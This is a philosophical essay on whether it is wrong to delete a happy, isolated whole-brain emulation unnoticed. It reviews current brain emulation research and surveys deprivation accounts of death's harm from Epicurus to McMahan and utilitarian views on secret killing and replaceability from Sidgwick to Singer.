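# Is it wrong to shut down an emulated person to free the hardware when no one would notice?

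## The case of the isolated emulation

A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces the causal structure of a particular brain closely enough to do what that brain does. If such software ever emulates a human brain, it may give rise to an emulated person, with the memories and character of the person whose brain was copied. Programs can be stopped, restarted and copied in ways that bodies cannot, so we can't apply familiar judgments about killing to emulated people without further argument.

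Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Value of a Computational Process?* (9 July 2012) describes a case that brings most of the difficulties together. Someone in the future is living a happy and fulfilling life when they have a severe accident. Their brain is preserved and fully scanned in time, and they come back running in an emulator on a computer. They then ask for solitude, cut off all communication with the rest of the world, and are delighted that they can finally explore how introverted they are. Kaufman says he doesn't imagine doing this himself but can respect the choice. Then someone suggests turning the emulation off, because nobody will know the difference and the hardware could be used for something else. Kaufman writes that turning it off "seems wrong."

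He gives no argument for it. The verdict is an intuition, and how much weight it can bear depends on what exactly he asks the reader to imagine. (He goes on to infer that the running program has value for its own sake, which is a further step and could fail even if the verdict is right.)

Kaufman stipulates that the emulated person is "still a person and they still count", so a reader who doubts that software can be a person is rejecting the scenario rather than his verdict on it. The person is happy, which rules out mercy as a reason for the shutdown. They have no contact with anyone, so outsiders would lose little. The person also chose this isolation. Kaufman draws no conclusion from that, but someone who asks others to stay away has made a request that shutting them down would not seem to respect.

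He does not say whether an earlier state of the emulation, such as the scan made after the accident, is stored as a backup, or whether a second copy is running somewhere else. "Something else" could be another person's life or a batch of invoices. He also does not say who owns the machine, who pays for the electricity, or whether anyone would ask the recluse first. At least some of these details probably matter, and people who disagree about the case may well be making different assumptions about them.

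### What exists today

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation, following a 2008 framework by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail, so that it behaves as the original does for the same reasons. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would reach the memory trace or report that there isn't one. Nobody can run that test in Kaufman's case, because the recluse answers no questions, so an outsider would have to rely on records of how engineers built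 the program.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of one imaged in enough detail to show individual synapses is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons among the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Researchers have run simulations the size of a human brain as feasibility tests. One had 86 billion simplified neurons, with connections estimated from brain imaging, and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 graphics processors. MxSchons GmbH, the firm that coordinated the 2025 report, says the main bottleneck is experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. According to the Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026), scientists think full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish could come in three to eight years and a human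 one in a few decades. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the project behind the report, also expects a human emulation in decades rather than years. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) write in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that fine-grained human emulations may not be feasible for decades, "if ever". In his footnote to the case, Kaufman says only that he thinks emulation will be possible, "but not for a while". He had earlier guessed "probably hundreds of years" in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a review of failed attempts to emulate a nematode worm.

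Claims to have uploaded an animal need care. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed 91% behavioural accuracy for a wiring map joined to a very simple model of the neuron. Only the layout of the wiring and the number of contacts in that model come from measurement, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). Another program predicted the type of each synapse from images, and every neuron has the same firing threshold because nobody can measure thresholds cell by cell. Two weeks after the announcement, a preprint described a network based on a worm's wiring that steered a digital fly's body, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. So a lifelike fly on a screen is weak evidence that an emulated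 fly brain controls it. Kaufman's *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) had objected to similar publicity about worms. The newest large project is a "digital twin" of the human brain, which Stanford University announced in November 2026. It will learn from about 14,000 hours of imaging of roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Non-invasive imaging cannot resolve single neurons, so by the definitions above the result would be a simulation.

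### Two senses of "no one would notice"

The person who proposes the shutdown says that no one will know the difference. Taken literally, this means that no one in the outside world could tell whether the emulation was still running. It can also suggest that the emulated person would not notice. A computer can halt between two steps of a calculation, leaving the program no final moment in which to register pain or the thought that this is the end. Kaufman never says that the shutdown would happen this way, but his case allows it, and the question is hardest when it does.

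"No one would notice" can mean that no outsider would notice or that the emulation itself wouldn't, and either can be true without the other. Someone who shoots a famous man in his sleep kills a person who notices nothing, but the whole country notices the death. Someone who warns the isolated emulation an hour ahead, over a channel nobody else can read, causes a death that the victim dreads and no outsider detects. The two senses also support different conclusions. If outsiders can't tell, the shutdown causes them no grief or fear, but this has no bearing on how it affects the emulation. If the emulation feels nothing, the shutdown causes them no pain or dread, but it is still an open question whether losing decades of happy life is bad for someone who never finds out.

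Even the claim about outsiders is weaker than it sounds. Whoever turns off the machine knows, and other people may still care about a recluse. Suppose the recluse has a sister who never expects to hear from them again but is glad to think of them enjoying the quiet. After the shutdown, she would be glad about something false. Kaufman stipulates that she never finds out, but she would still care what happened to them.

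### Pause, deletion and copies

"Turning off" is also ambiguous, in a way that rarely matters for people with bodies. It could mean pausing the emulation, which stops it but keeps its exact state so that it can resume, or deleting it, which stops it and destroys every record from which it could resume.

The recluse could not detect a pause from the inside, because the next state follows the last one and someone who has given up all contact has no outside clock to compare with their own. If the program were restarted after a week or a century, the recluse would have lost no experienced time. A pause would also give the proposer most of what they say they want. According to the Allen Institute's article, a human emulation would need computing power on the order of an entire data centre, so there is a serious reason to want the hardware for other things. A paused emulation would still need storage,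 but far less hardware than that. Zanichelli and colleagues put the memory for a simulated mouse neuron at 15 to 30 kilobytes, and if human neurons needed about the same, 86 billion of them would need between one and three petabytes. This figure is rough, and a faithful emulation might need much more detail per neuron. Still, pausing seems to be a milder option for anyone who wants the processors and has nothing against the recluse, and Kaufman's proposer never mentions it.

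The value of pausing an emulation depends on how likely someone is to restart it. If nobody ever does, the emulation has no further experience, just as if it had been deleted, and only the possibility of more remains. On the day it begins, a shutdown counts as a pause whether someone sincerely plans to restart the machine next year or the disk will sit in a cupboard until it decays.

Kaufman points out that computational processes are far more flexible than brains, since one could run many copies of a person, speed them up or slow them down, or replay one stretch of their experience, "perhaps the happiest few moments". A copy here is a second running emulation that starts from the same state as the first, and the two diverge as soon as different things happen to them. If an operator deletes one a second after the split, nearly everything in it continues in the other, but deleting it twenty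 years later destroys twenty years of memories, habits and half-finished thoughts that exist nowhere else. So we shouldn't expect one answer to whether deleting a copy is wrong.

Suppose the accident victim has two running copies, one a recluse and the other living among friends. The friends would say, with some justification, that the person they know is fine, but shutting down the recluse might still harm someone. In the starkest reading of Kaufman's case, which is probably the one he had in mind, there is no second copy or backup, and shutting down the emulation deletes it.

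### Making the world worse, harming someone and wronging someone

The word "wrong" in Kaufman's verdict also has more than one meaning. An act can make the world worse, meaning its outcome has less value than some alternative would have had, no matter who enjoys that value. It can harm someone by setting back their interests. Or it can wrong someone by violating a duty owed to them in particular. In a paper about the treatment of artificial minds, including emulations, Bradley and Saad assume that harming someone wrongs them unless there is a justification. They also assume that there can be wrongs without harms, as when a person takes undue risks with another and by luck nothing comes of it.

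Suppose an operator sets the recluse's machine to erase itself if a coin lands heads, and the coin lands tails. The recluse has lost nothing but still has a complaint against the operator.

Harming someone, wronging them and making the world worse can also be separated in other ways. Suppose the operator deletes the recluse and starts an equally happy person on the same machine. If death is a harm, the operator has harmed the recluse, but total happiness might not fall. Or suppose the operator could start a happy emulation on an idle machine but doesn't. If the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, the world is worse than it could have been, though the operator has harmed nobody. Many people would deny that anything has gone wrong in this case. And if the recluse agreed before the scan, freely and with full information, to give the machine back after fifty years, taking it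 back then might harm them without wronging them.

Both of the proposer's reasons bear mainly on the first charge, that the shutdown makes the world worse. Secrecy removes bad effects on other people and the new use of the hardware adds good ones, so perhaps the world is no worse on balance. Someone could accept all of this and still hold that the shutdown harms or wrongs the recluse. To answer those charges, the proposer would need a reason to think either that the recluse loses nothing by dying or that they have no claim against losing their life, but the proposal as Kaufman reports it contains neither.

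### The questions that follow

Several separate disputes meet in this case, some of them much older than computers.

- Does a death harm the person who dies, if they never feel it coming and are not around afterwards to miss anything? If it doesn't, the wrong in deleting the recluse, supposing there is one, has to lie somewhere other than in harm to them.
- Could a replacement make up for the loss? The "something else" that the hardware might run could be another person, just as happy.
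- Does it matter whether the recluse is the same person as the accident victim? Kaufman takes for granted that the victim survives the scan. Someone who thinks that the victim died on the table must still decide what to make of the contented individual who woke up in the computer.
- Is anyone there? Kaufman stipulates that there is. A real operator would have a machine that draws power and sends no messages, and would have to act on a guess.
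- Do copies and backups change the answer, and does it depend on how old the backup is or how long ago the copies parted?
- Who has a claim on the hardware? An emulated person can stay alive only on a machine that may belong to somebody else, and the owner may want it back.

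## Whether an unfelt death harms the one who dies, from Epicurus to the deprivation account

Someone who wants the recluse's hardware could borrow a defence from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who wrote about 2,300 years ago. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he tells his reader to get used to the belief that death "is nothing to us". He was comforting people who feared their own deaths, and he doesn't recommend killing anyone. But if he is right, an unfelt death doesn't harm the one who dies, and the most obvious objection to deleting the recluse fails.

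### Epicurus and Lucretius

Epicurus compresses his argument into a few sentences. Spelled out, and drawing on the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), an entry last revised in July 2026, it goes like this:

1. Only experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves: pleasant ones are good and painful ones are bad.
2. Anything else is good or bad for a person only if it causes them to have such experiences.
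3. Being dead is not an experience, because death removes all awareness.
4. Being dead causes the dead person no experiences, because a person and their death never exist at the same time.
5. So being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who has died.

Epicurus doesn't state premise 2 explicitly, but his argument depends on something like it. Premises 1 and 2 together amount to the assumption that nothing can harm a person unless it gives them a bad experience.

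The argument fits many human deaths badly, because dying can be slow and painful, and the argument gives no reason to think that such dying is harmless. It fits an instant shutdown without warning exactly, since the recluse has no dread beforehand and no process of dying to feel.

The recluse also comes close to the Epicurean ideal, a life that is free from pain and mental trouble and needs nothing more. An Epicurean might say that someone this content already has every good, and that another forty years would only repeat it. Epicurus doesn't quite say this in the letter. He writes that the wise seek the most pleasant time and "not merely that which is longest", which allows that length matters somewhat.

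Epicurus's argument applies to biological people as well as emulated ones. If it works, painlessly killing a hermit asleep in a forest cabin does the hermit no harm, and anyone who uses the argument to justify deleting the recluse has to accept that.

The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, compared the time after death to the time before birth, which he called its mirror. Nobody finds the time before their birth grim, so it seems irrational to object to the time after their death. Likewise, the recluse will be as absent from the machine after the deletion as before anyone loaded the scan.

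### Harms that nobody notices

Thomas Nagel (1970), in *Death*, questions the view that only felt things can be bad for us. On that view, a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back suffers no misfortune as long as they are polite to his face. Nagel thinks discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because the betrayal was already bad for them. This reverses the explanation an Epicurean could give, that betrayal is bad because people tend to find out and suffer.

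The betrayed man is alive while his friends laugh at him, so an Epicurean could give up premise 1 and still insist that the dead can't be harmed because they no longer exist. Nagel gives another example that is closer to death, in which a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies all his remaining desires, and he doesn't mind his condition. There is nothing unfortunate about being a contented infant, but most people would still call the injury a severe misfortune, above all for him. Nagel concludes that to identify who has suffered this misfortune, we have to consider the man's history and possibilities as well as his current state.

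Engineers could do something similar to an emulated person. Suppose an operator frees memory for someone else by reducing the recluse to a simple, cheerful process that enjoys warmth and light. The recluse feels nothing during the edit and is content afterwards. If this is a catastrophe for the recluse, it is hard to see how deleting the cheerful process as well could make it harmless.

Premise 2 is also weak because an event can be bad for a person by preventing good things. A sedative that makes someone sleep through a celebration can be bad for them without causing any pain, just as an anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, whether or not it causes any pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses cases like these to make the point. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, can accept it and so doesn't have to agree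 with Epicurus about death.

### The deprivation account

The deprivation account holds that death harms a person by taking away the good life they would otherwise have had. In its simplest version, the size of the harm is a subtraction:

**harm of a death = welfare of the life the person would have had − welfare of the life they did have**

A negative result means the death benefited the person, as it might if they had only misery ahead. The formula compares two possible lives of one person, so a happy replacement on the same machine would not reduce the recluse's loss.

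Suppose the recluse has had 30 good years and would have 40 more if not deleted, and each good year counts as one unit. These are subjective years, each a year's worth of experience however long the machine takes to produce it. Deletion leaves the recluse with a life of 30 units instead of 70, so the harm is 40 units. The lost years would have taken 40 calendar years at normal speed, or 0.4 calendar years (about 146 days) if the machine ran 100 times faster.

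Nagel's discussion of freezing people and reviving them later bears on whether the recluse has lost forty years or five months, though he doesn't discuss emulations. He thinks it would be inappropriate to pity people while they were frozen if the freezing didn't shorten their conscious lives. Someone frozen for three hundred years might experience only a sharp discontinuity.

This suggests an answer for emulated people. A machine that works for one second and then halts for 99 produces experience at a hundredth of its usual rate. If the halts don't harm the person, then neither does running slowly, and running quickly doesn't benefit them, as long as the same experiences occur. So we should measure the loss in subjective time, and the recluse loses forty subjective years at either speed.

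How much calendar time passes can matter when a person's good depends on the outside world. Nagel mentions that someone revived after centuries may find their friends dead and the language changed. The recluse has given up contact with the outside world.

Calendar time does matter to whoever wants the hardware. If the recluse runs at 100 times normal speed, the proposer could let them live all 40 subjective years by waiting 146 days, rather than the 40 years it would take at normal speed. Running the emulation faster therefore leaves the harm of deletion unchanged but greatly shortens the wait needed to avoid it.

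All of this assumes that the recluse has a fixed amount of experience left. If the machine will instead be available for a fixed time, the emulation's speed changes the size of the loss.

| Running speed | Calendar time for 40 subjective years | Subjective time in 40 calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times slower than normal | 4,000 years | 0.4 years |
| Normal | 40 years | 40 years |
| 100 times faster than normal | 0.4 years | 4,000 years |

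The slow case is roughly the speed of the human-scale feasibility test that Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

An emulated person could lose far more by dying than a human usually does. Bradley and Saad make this point in a footnote about Emma, an imaginary emulation. If being digital gave her an indefinitely long life or a greater capacity to enjoy good things, they write, death "would deprive her of much more". They assume here that nobody otherwise mistreats her.

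This is a conditional claim, not an estimate. In the same story, Emma's developers run her for about ten million subjective years in just under two calendar years. But they often reset her to earlier states, because her performance falls drastically if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. A machine could therefore run an emulated person for thousands of subjective years without that person having one long, good life.

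It is also unclear which possible lives the formula should count. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who decides to hand over a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke first. The intended recipient's life goes much worse than it would have, yet it's odd to say that the stroke harmed the recipient. Similarly, if an operator could speed up the recluse's machine but doesn't, the recluse may have fewer subjective years, but this doesn't seem like a harm comparable to killing. One response is that we are harmed by losing what we have, and not always by failing to get more. On this view, deletion would still harm the recluse, because their life is already under way.

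Another difficulty arises if a second operator would have deleted the recluse an hour later anyway. Under the formula, the first operator deprived the recluse of only an hour of life. This may be an accurate account of the difference the first deletion made, but it does little to excuse the operator.

### When the harm happens

An Epicurean can still ask when the recluse is worse off. Before the deletion they are alive and happy, and afterwards they no longer exist to be worse off.

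Some philosophers answer that death can harm a person before it happens. George Pitcher suggested that someone may already be worse off if their coming death will defeat a desire they have now. Julian Lamont instead dates the harm to the moment when an event makes the loss certain, which can be the moment of death. But the flu seems to make us worse off when we are ill, not when we are infected.

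Neil Feit and Ben Bradley (not the Bradley who co-wrote with Saad) date the harm to the time after death when the person would have been enjoying the good things they lost. For the recluse, this would be 40 years on a normal machine or 146 days on a fast one. But someone who no longer exists doesn't seem to have any level of welfare, not even zero, just as a bag of concrete lacks joy without doing badly.

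The best reply is probably that the harm has no date. Fred Feldman treats the claim that a death is bad for someone as a timeless truth that one lifetime contains less welfare than another. Nagel similarly says that the person who suffers the loss must have a place in time, but the loss need not. This answer fits the deprivation formula, which never required a date. It does mean giving up the idea that whatever harms us must make us worse off at some particular time. But Nagel's example of a man who cheerfully wastes his life trying to communicate with asparagus plants makes that idea doubtful, because the man's life goes badly even though he may never have a bad moment.

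### Why the time before birth seems different

Nagel answers Lucretius by arguing that nobody could have been born much earlier than they were, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. A person who dies could have lived longer, so death deprives them of time in a way that a late birth doesn't.

Nagel later had doubts about his account. In a footnote to a reprint of the essay, he discusses Robert Nozick's fantasy of people who develop from spores that have existed for ages. If someone found a way to hatch the spores early, people could live thousands of years longer, and a person who hatched late could regret the missing years. Nagel admits that this regret would still differ from what many people feel about death, and that his account doesn't explain why.

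Emulation would make this a practical problem, since a scan could sit in storage for fifty years before anyone started it. The philosopher Frederik Kaufman (not the Kaufman who described the recluse) argues that a person, as distinct from a human organism, could not have existed earlier than they did, because the time when their particular consciousness emerges is essential to who they are. But the scan of an accident victim records a mind that had already formed, so his argument doesn't show that the emulation couldn't have been started earlier.

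Another reply appeals to our different attitudes to the past and the future. Derek Parfit argued that we prefer good things to lie ahead of us and bad things to lie behind, although he thought this bias unfortunate. In *Death's Badness and Time-Relativity*, Cyr defends John Martin Fischer and Anthony Brueckner's view that it is rational to regard the time before birth and the time after death differently. A simpler reason to want more future rather than more past is that we can carry out our current plans only in the future. The recluse wants to explore how introverted they are, and coming into existence earlier wouldn't help them finish.

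Even if the time before we exist and the time after we die were alike, it wouldn't follow that death is harmless. Lucretius assumes that we should extend our calm about the past to the future, but we could just as consistently conclude that a late start is sometimes a loss too. If someone leaves a scan in a drawer while the only machine that can run it wears out, the scanned person may well have missed something.

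### Williams on reasons to go on living

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams offered a different explanation of why death is bad. Some of our desires apply only if we are going to be alive. A woman who wants to die may still want food and warm clothes for as long as she lives, but these desires give her no reason to live longer. A father may want his daughter to have a good start in life whether or not he is there to see it, and because he could help her, this desire gives him a reason to stay alive. Williams called desires like the father's categorical. A death that thwarts them is a misfortune even if the person never feels it, because a desire can be thwarted without the person knowing.

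On this view, whether deletion harms the recluse depends on what they want. If they are halfway through a long piece of music, or want to understand themselves better, deletion stops them. But some contented people want little more than to be comfortable while they are alive. If the recluse is like this, deletion may not thwart any desire that gives them a reason to live, even if they would have had forty more happy years.

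That seems like the wrong result. The Stanford entry discusses a related strategy of trying to make death harmless by keeping only desires that death can't defeat. This fails because death also prevents people from forming and satisfying new desires. The recluse may have no plans today and still take up astronomy next spring. To count missing that as a loss, we need to consider the life they would have had as well as their current desires.

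Williams also thought that an endless life would be bad for us. He argued that we would either run out of categorical desires and become bored, or replace them so thoroughly that our later selves would have little to do with our present aims. *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021) reports that most critics reply that we can't be confident we would run out of things to live for. If Williams is right, the boredom would presumably depend on how much time a person had experienced, so an emulated person running 100 times faster than normal would reach it in fewer calendar years. His argument gives some reason not to treat 4,000 more years of life as a hundred times better than 40, though it matters little for someone who has only 40 left.

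### McMahan on weak links to the future

Jeff McMahan accepts that death is bad because of what it takes away, but he denies that its badness depends only on how much good life is lost. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) and a later essay, *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, he objects that this view makes death worst immediately after someone begins to exist, when they have the most life to lose. If we begin to exist before birth, dying would then be worse for a fetus than for a young adult, which he finds deeply implausible.

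His solution is to discount future goods according to how weakly the person is linked to the future self who would enjoy them. The links include memories, lasting intentions, character traits and the continuing capacity for consciousness. A fetus has hardly any psychological links to its adult future, so it has only a weak interest in reaching that future. An adult's links are much stronger, though they normally weaken over time.

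McMahan gives no numbers, but suppose we count the recluse's next ten years in full, the following decade at 80%, the one after that at 60% and the last at 40%. The loss is then 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 = 28 units instead of 40. Running the machine faster wouldn't change this result if the links fade with experience rather than calendar time.

A contented recluse might have unusually strong links to their future, because they meet nobody new and may keep the same habits and interests for decades. McMahan's discount would then be small. If they instead became a very different person in their solitude, deletion would harm them less. So settled, unambitious contentment tends to increase the loss on McMahan's view, but on Williams's view the recluse may lose very little.

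McMahan's view is hard to apply to an emulated person because he counts two mental states as psychologically connected only if they belong to the same functional brain matter. He says that if a perfect replica were about to replace him, he would have no self-interested reason to care about its future. The recluse has no brain matter, so McMahan's view, taken literally, might imply that the recluse has no self-interested stake in their own next day and loses nothing by deletion. We could adapt the view by substituting computer hardware for brain tissue, but then moving the program to another machine might break the connections even if the recluse noticed nothing. Parfit thought the physical cause of the connections didn't matter, so he could count the recluse's connections in full. Which of them is right depends on what personal survival involves.

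McMahan doesn't think that a small harm makes killing acceptable, either. In a 1992 draft, *Preferences, Death, and Killing*, he had assumed that, other things being equal, killing is more wrong the worse the death is for the victim. In the later essay he considers a person who will die within a day and will only lie in bed until then. This person has very little to lose, but killing them painlessly still seems seriously wrong, which McMahan explains by saying that it fails to respect an autonomous person. Killing the recluse could be wrong for the same reason, since they have decided how they want to live and asked others to leave them alone.

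## Secret killing and replacement in utilitarian ethics, from Sidgwick to Singer

A utilitarian can accept that deletion would deprive the recluse of forty good years and still ask what the hardware would be used for instead. According to classical utilitarianism, an act is right if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over pain, whoever feels them. Killing people almost never passes this test. In *The Wrongness of Killing*, Ebert (2016) lists the reasons a utilitarian can give against it: the victim's pain and terror, the happiness they would have had, the killer's remorse and punishment, the grief of family and friends, and the fear that spreads to strangers.

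Critics of utilitarianism pointed out that some killings would have few of these effects. A sudden, painless killing involves no pain or terror. If the victim has no close friends and nobody finds out, it also causes no grief, punishment or public fear. Most people still think such a killing is wrong, so it became a standard test of whether utilitarians could explain why. Kaufman's recluse fits the description almost perfectly, but philosophers had been arguing about similar victims for decades.

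### Sidgwick on acts that are right only in secret

The idea that secrecy can change whether an act is right goes back at least to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. In *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), he points out that an act can be harmless when one person does it but disastrous if everyone does, just as an army may break a bridge that a single traveller can cross safely. Universal celibacy would end the human race, but nobody blames a person who stays celibate, because there is no danger that everyone will copy them.

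Sidgwick therefore concluded that if an act does harm mainly by setting an example or weakening trust, it may be right to do it in secret and wrong to do it in public. He knew most people would reject this conclusion. He added that utilitarians should keep fairly quiet about it, since the belief that secrecy can make an act right would do harm if it spread.

Sidgwick's examples here include lying about a secret ballot and taking part in a rebellion. He doesn't discuss secret killing, but his reasoning easily extends to it. If operators announced that they would delete anyone who lived alone, many emulated people would be frightened, whereas one deletion that nobody discovers frightens no one. But secrecy only prevents the harm that an act does through other people's knowledge of it, and any other harm remains.

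### Henson's unhappy victim and Glover's two kinds of objection

Richard Henson used secret killing to attack utilitarianism directly in a 1971 article, *Utilitarianism and the Wrongness of Killing*. As Ebert reconstructs the argument, someone who dies painlessly now will have no more pleasure or pain, so their future balance is zero. If they would otherwise have had slightly more pain than pleasure, say a balance of −5, zero is an improvement. Other people aside, utilitarians should therefore kill anyone who is moderately unhappy and whom few would miss. Henson assumed that only one person in two has more pleasure than pain ahead, and called the result "a sort of cancerous euthanasia".

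L. W. Sumner replied that utilitarians must compare all the available acts. If someone could befriend the unhappy person and raise their balance to +5, killing them at zero isn't the best option. Ebert thinks this reply works for most people but fails for some, such as a terminally ill woman whose pain no doctor can relieve and who still doesn't want to die. A utilitarian can condemn killing her because of her family's grief and the public's fear. Ebert objects that these are the wrong reasons, because what is wrong with killing her should have something to do with her.

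Unlike Henson's victim, the recluse is happy, so a utilitarian can object to the deletion for the recluse's sake alone. Henson's argument would help the proposer only if the recluse had become miserable, and someone who has cut off all contact gives outsiders no evidence of that.

Henson thought that utilitarians who maximise average rather than total happiness faced an even bigger problem, because killing anyone below the average raises it. On their view, it could be right to kill even a happy recluse. If nine people have 60 units of welfare ahead of them and the recluse has 50, the average is 59, and deleting the recluse raises it to 60.

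In *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977), Glover distinguishes more clearly between direct objections to killing, which concern the person who dies, and objections based on side effects. The direct objections rest partly on the value that being alive has for the person, and partly on respect for their autonomy, their right to run their own life. The side effects include the family's suffering, the loss to society and the act's influence on how others behave, according to *The Meaning of Killing*, a review of the book's French translation in La Vie des idées. Glover thinks side effects are the main objection to killing fetuses and newborn babies.

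Shutting down the recluse unnoticed avoids only the objections based on side effects. The recluse still has a life they find worthwhile and want to live. Glover also denies that killing someone is much worse in itself than deliberately letting them die. So an owner who stopped paying for the recluse's electricity, intending the machine to fail, would face the same direct objections as one who shut it down.

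### Replaceability and a worked example

The proposer could admit that the recluse's lost happiness matters but argue that ending one good life is no loss overall if an equally good one starts in its place. Peter Singer defended this idea, called replaceability, for some animals in the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1979).

Singer's argument concerned animals that are conscious but have no idea of themselves as beings with a future. Such an animal can't want to go on living, so killing it painlessly doesn't thwart a wish to live. The killing does prevent pleasure, but in Singer's view the value of pleasure doesn't depend on who has it, so a new animal with an equally pleasant life makes up for the loss. He also pointed out that because creating a miserable being seems bad, it is hard to explain why creating a happy one isn't good.

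Whether this reasoning extends to people depends on whose welfare counts. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it. Singer contrasted this with the prior existence view, which counts only individuals who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. Persson (1995), in *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable*, recounts that Singer tentatively suggested applying the total view to beings without self-consciousness and the prior existence view to beings with it, but dropped the suggestion in his second edition.

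Suppose that A, the recluse, has 50 units of welfare ahead. After deleting A, the operator could use the hardware to start B, a new emulated person, who would have either 50 or 60 units. Or the hardware could run a spreadsheet that is worth one unit to its owner. If we ignore side effects, and assume for now that the operator can't start B while A is running, the comparison looks like this:

| What runs after A's deletion | Total view | Prior existence view |
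|---|---|---|
| B, with 50 units | 50 against 50: no reason either way | 0 against 50: deletion is wrong |
| B, with 60 units | 60 against 50: deletion is required | 0 against 50: deletion is wrong |
| A spreadsheet | 1 against 50: deletion is wrong | 1 against 50: deletion is wrong |

On the total view, it is therefore wrong to shut down the recluse to run a spreadsheet, but not to run a slightly happier person. Singer makes a similar point in *Practical Ethics* about a hunter who shoots a duck. The hunter usually ends a pleasant life without starting another, which makes the shooting wrong on ordinary utilitarian grounds. Singer allows an exception if there are already as many ducks as the food supply can support, because the death then makes room for another duck.

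The same exception matters for emulated people. If there is a spare machine, the operator can start B without deleting A, and the total is 110 units. If there is only one machine, the operator could let A finish and then start B, which also gives 110. Deletion does better than waiting only if machine time is scarce. Suppose each life takes 40 years and the machine will last for 80. Running A and then B, who contributes 60 units, gives 110, but deleting A and running two people like B in turn gives 120. So a utilitarian who favours replacement has to show that the machine has no spare capacity now and won't have any later.

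The prior existence view protects the recluse in all three rows, but it has a serious problem. Suppose an operator could use an idle machine to start a person who would have nothing but misery. Apart from effects on others, the view gives no reason against doing so, because that person doesn't exist yet. Singer rejected the view as an account of preferences for this reason.

An operator could also get round the prior existence view in two steps, by first starting B on a borrowed machine and then having to choose between A and B when the lender wants the machine back. B exists by then, so B's 60 units count against A's 50. Perhaps we should judge the plan as a whole, in which case B's existence still depends on the operator's choice and B doesn't count. But if B is already running when a new operator takes over, the prior existence view seems to imply that the operator should keep B.

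### Singer's attempts to make people irreplaceable

For most of his career, Singer was a preference utilitarian, meaning he held that what matters is satisfying preferences. He thought this explained why people are not replaceable. People see themselves as existing over time and usually want to go on living, and killing them thwarts that preference. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, reviewing the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, asked why new preferences couldn't outweigh the desire to go on living. If other people's preferences can sometimes outweigh that desire, it seems that the replacement's could too, once the replacement exists and has them.

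Singer answered with what he called the debit view of preferences. He argued that a new desire is like a debt, and satisfying it only clears the debt. We don't make ourselves thirsty, for example, just because there is plenty of water to drink. On this view, if B came into existence with desires worth 60 units and satisfied them all, B's entry in the ledger would be −60 + 60 = 0, while A's thwarted desire to live would remain a debt.

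Singer saw that this would seem to make having children wrong, because nobody satisfies all their desires and so every new life would leave the ledger in debt. In the second edition (1993) he considered treating the debt as cleared if most of the person's desires were satisfied and their life was worth living, but admitted this looked ad hoc. He also suggested thinking of self-conscious lives as long and uncertain journeys, into which people have put different amounts of hope, time and effort. This fits the recluse fairly well, because they have already set out to explore their solitude, whereas B has made no plans and loses nothing by never setting out.

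The third edition (2011) kept the debit view but added that happiness has value apart from anyone's preferences. Singer had also stopped drawing a sharp line between beings who anticipate the future and beings who don't. In *Taking Life*, an online discussion of an extract from the book, Singer (2011) says that judgments about killing should reflect degrees of this ability. One participant asked how a preference utilitarian could object to being killed and replaced by a clone with more satisfied preferences. Singer replied that, on the debit view, satisfying the clone's preferences wouldn't compensate for thwarting the original's. But in the same comment he conceded that the debit view doesn't rule out killing one being to replace it with another with a much better life. So even at this stage, a B with 60 units would probably not have justified deleting the recluse, but a B with 5,000 might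 have.

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, argues that the debit view fails. The view fits thirst, but not the desires that give us reasons to live, which Williams called categorical. If finishing a piece of music only returned a composer to neutral, then on a theory that counts only preferences, nobody could have a good life, only a neutral one at best.

McMahan then argues that adding happiness doesn't rescue Singer's position:

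1. Every life contains some frustrated desires, so if we count preferences in Singer's way, every new life has a cost.
2. To avoid the conclusion that it is wrong to create people, Singer has to allow the happiness in a new life to outweigh this cost.
3. If happiness can outweigh frustrated desires, then enough happiness in new lives can also outweigh A's frustrated desire to go on living.
4. Singer could block this by insisting that no amount of happiness outweighs a frustrated desire, but he would then have to give up step 2.

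Utilitarians who simply add up welfare can't treat the boundary between A and B as morally important in itself. They therefore can't reply that B's happiness can make up for B's own disappointments but not for A's death, though that reply seems reasonable because we often accept harms for ourselves that we may not impose on others.

Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian. McMahan argues that this doesn't affect whether people are replaceable. That depends on whether a utilitarian counts the welfare of people who will exist only if we create them, and hedonists can take either view. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) grants that McMahan's essay "ably indicates the difficulties" of the third edition's mixed view. He offers no new defence and leaves it to younger philosophers to answer his critics.

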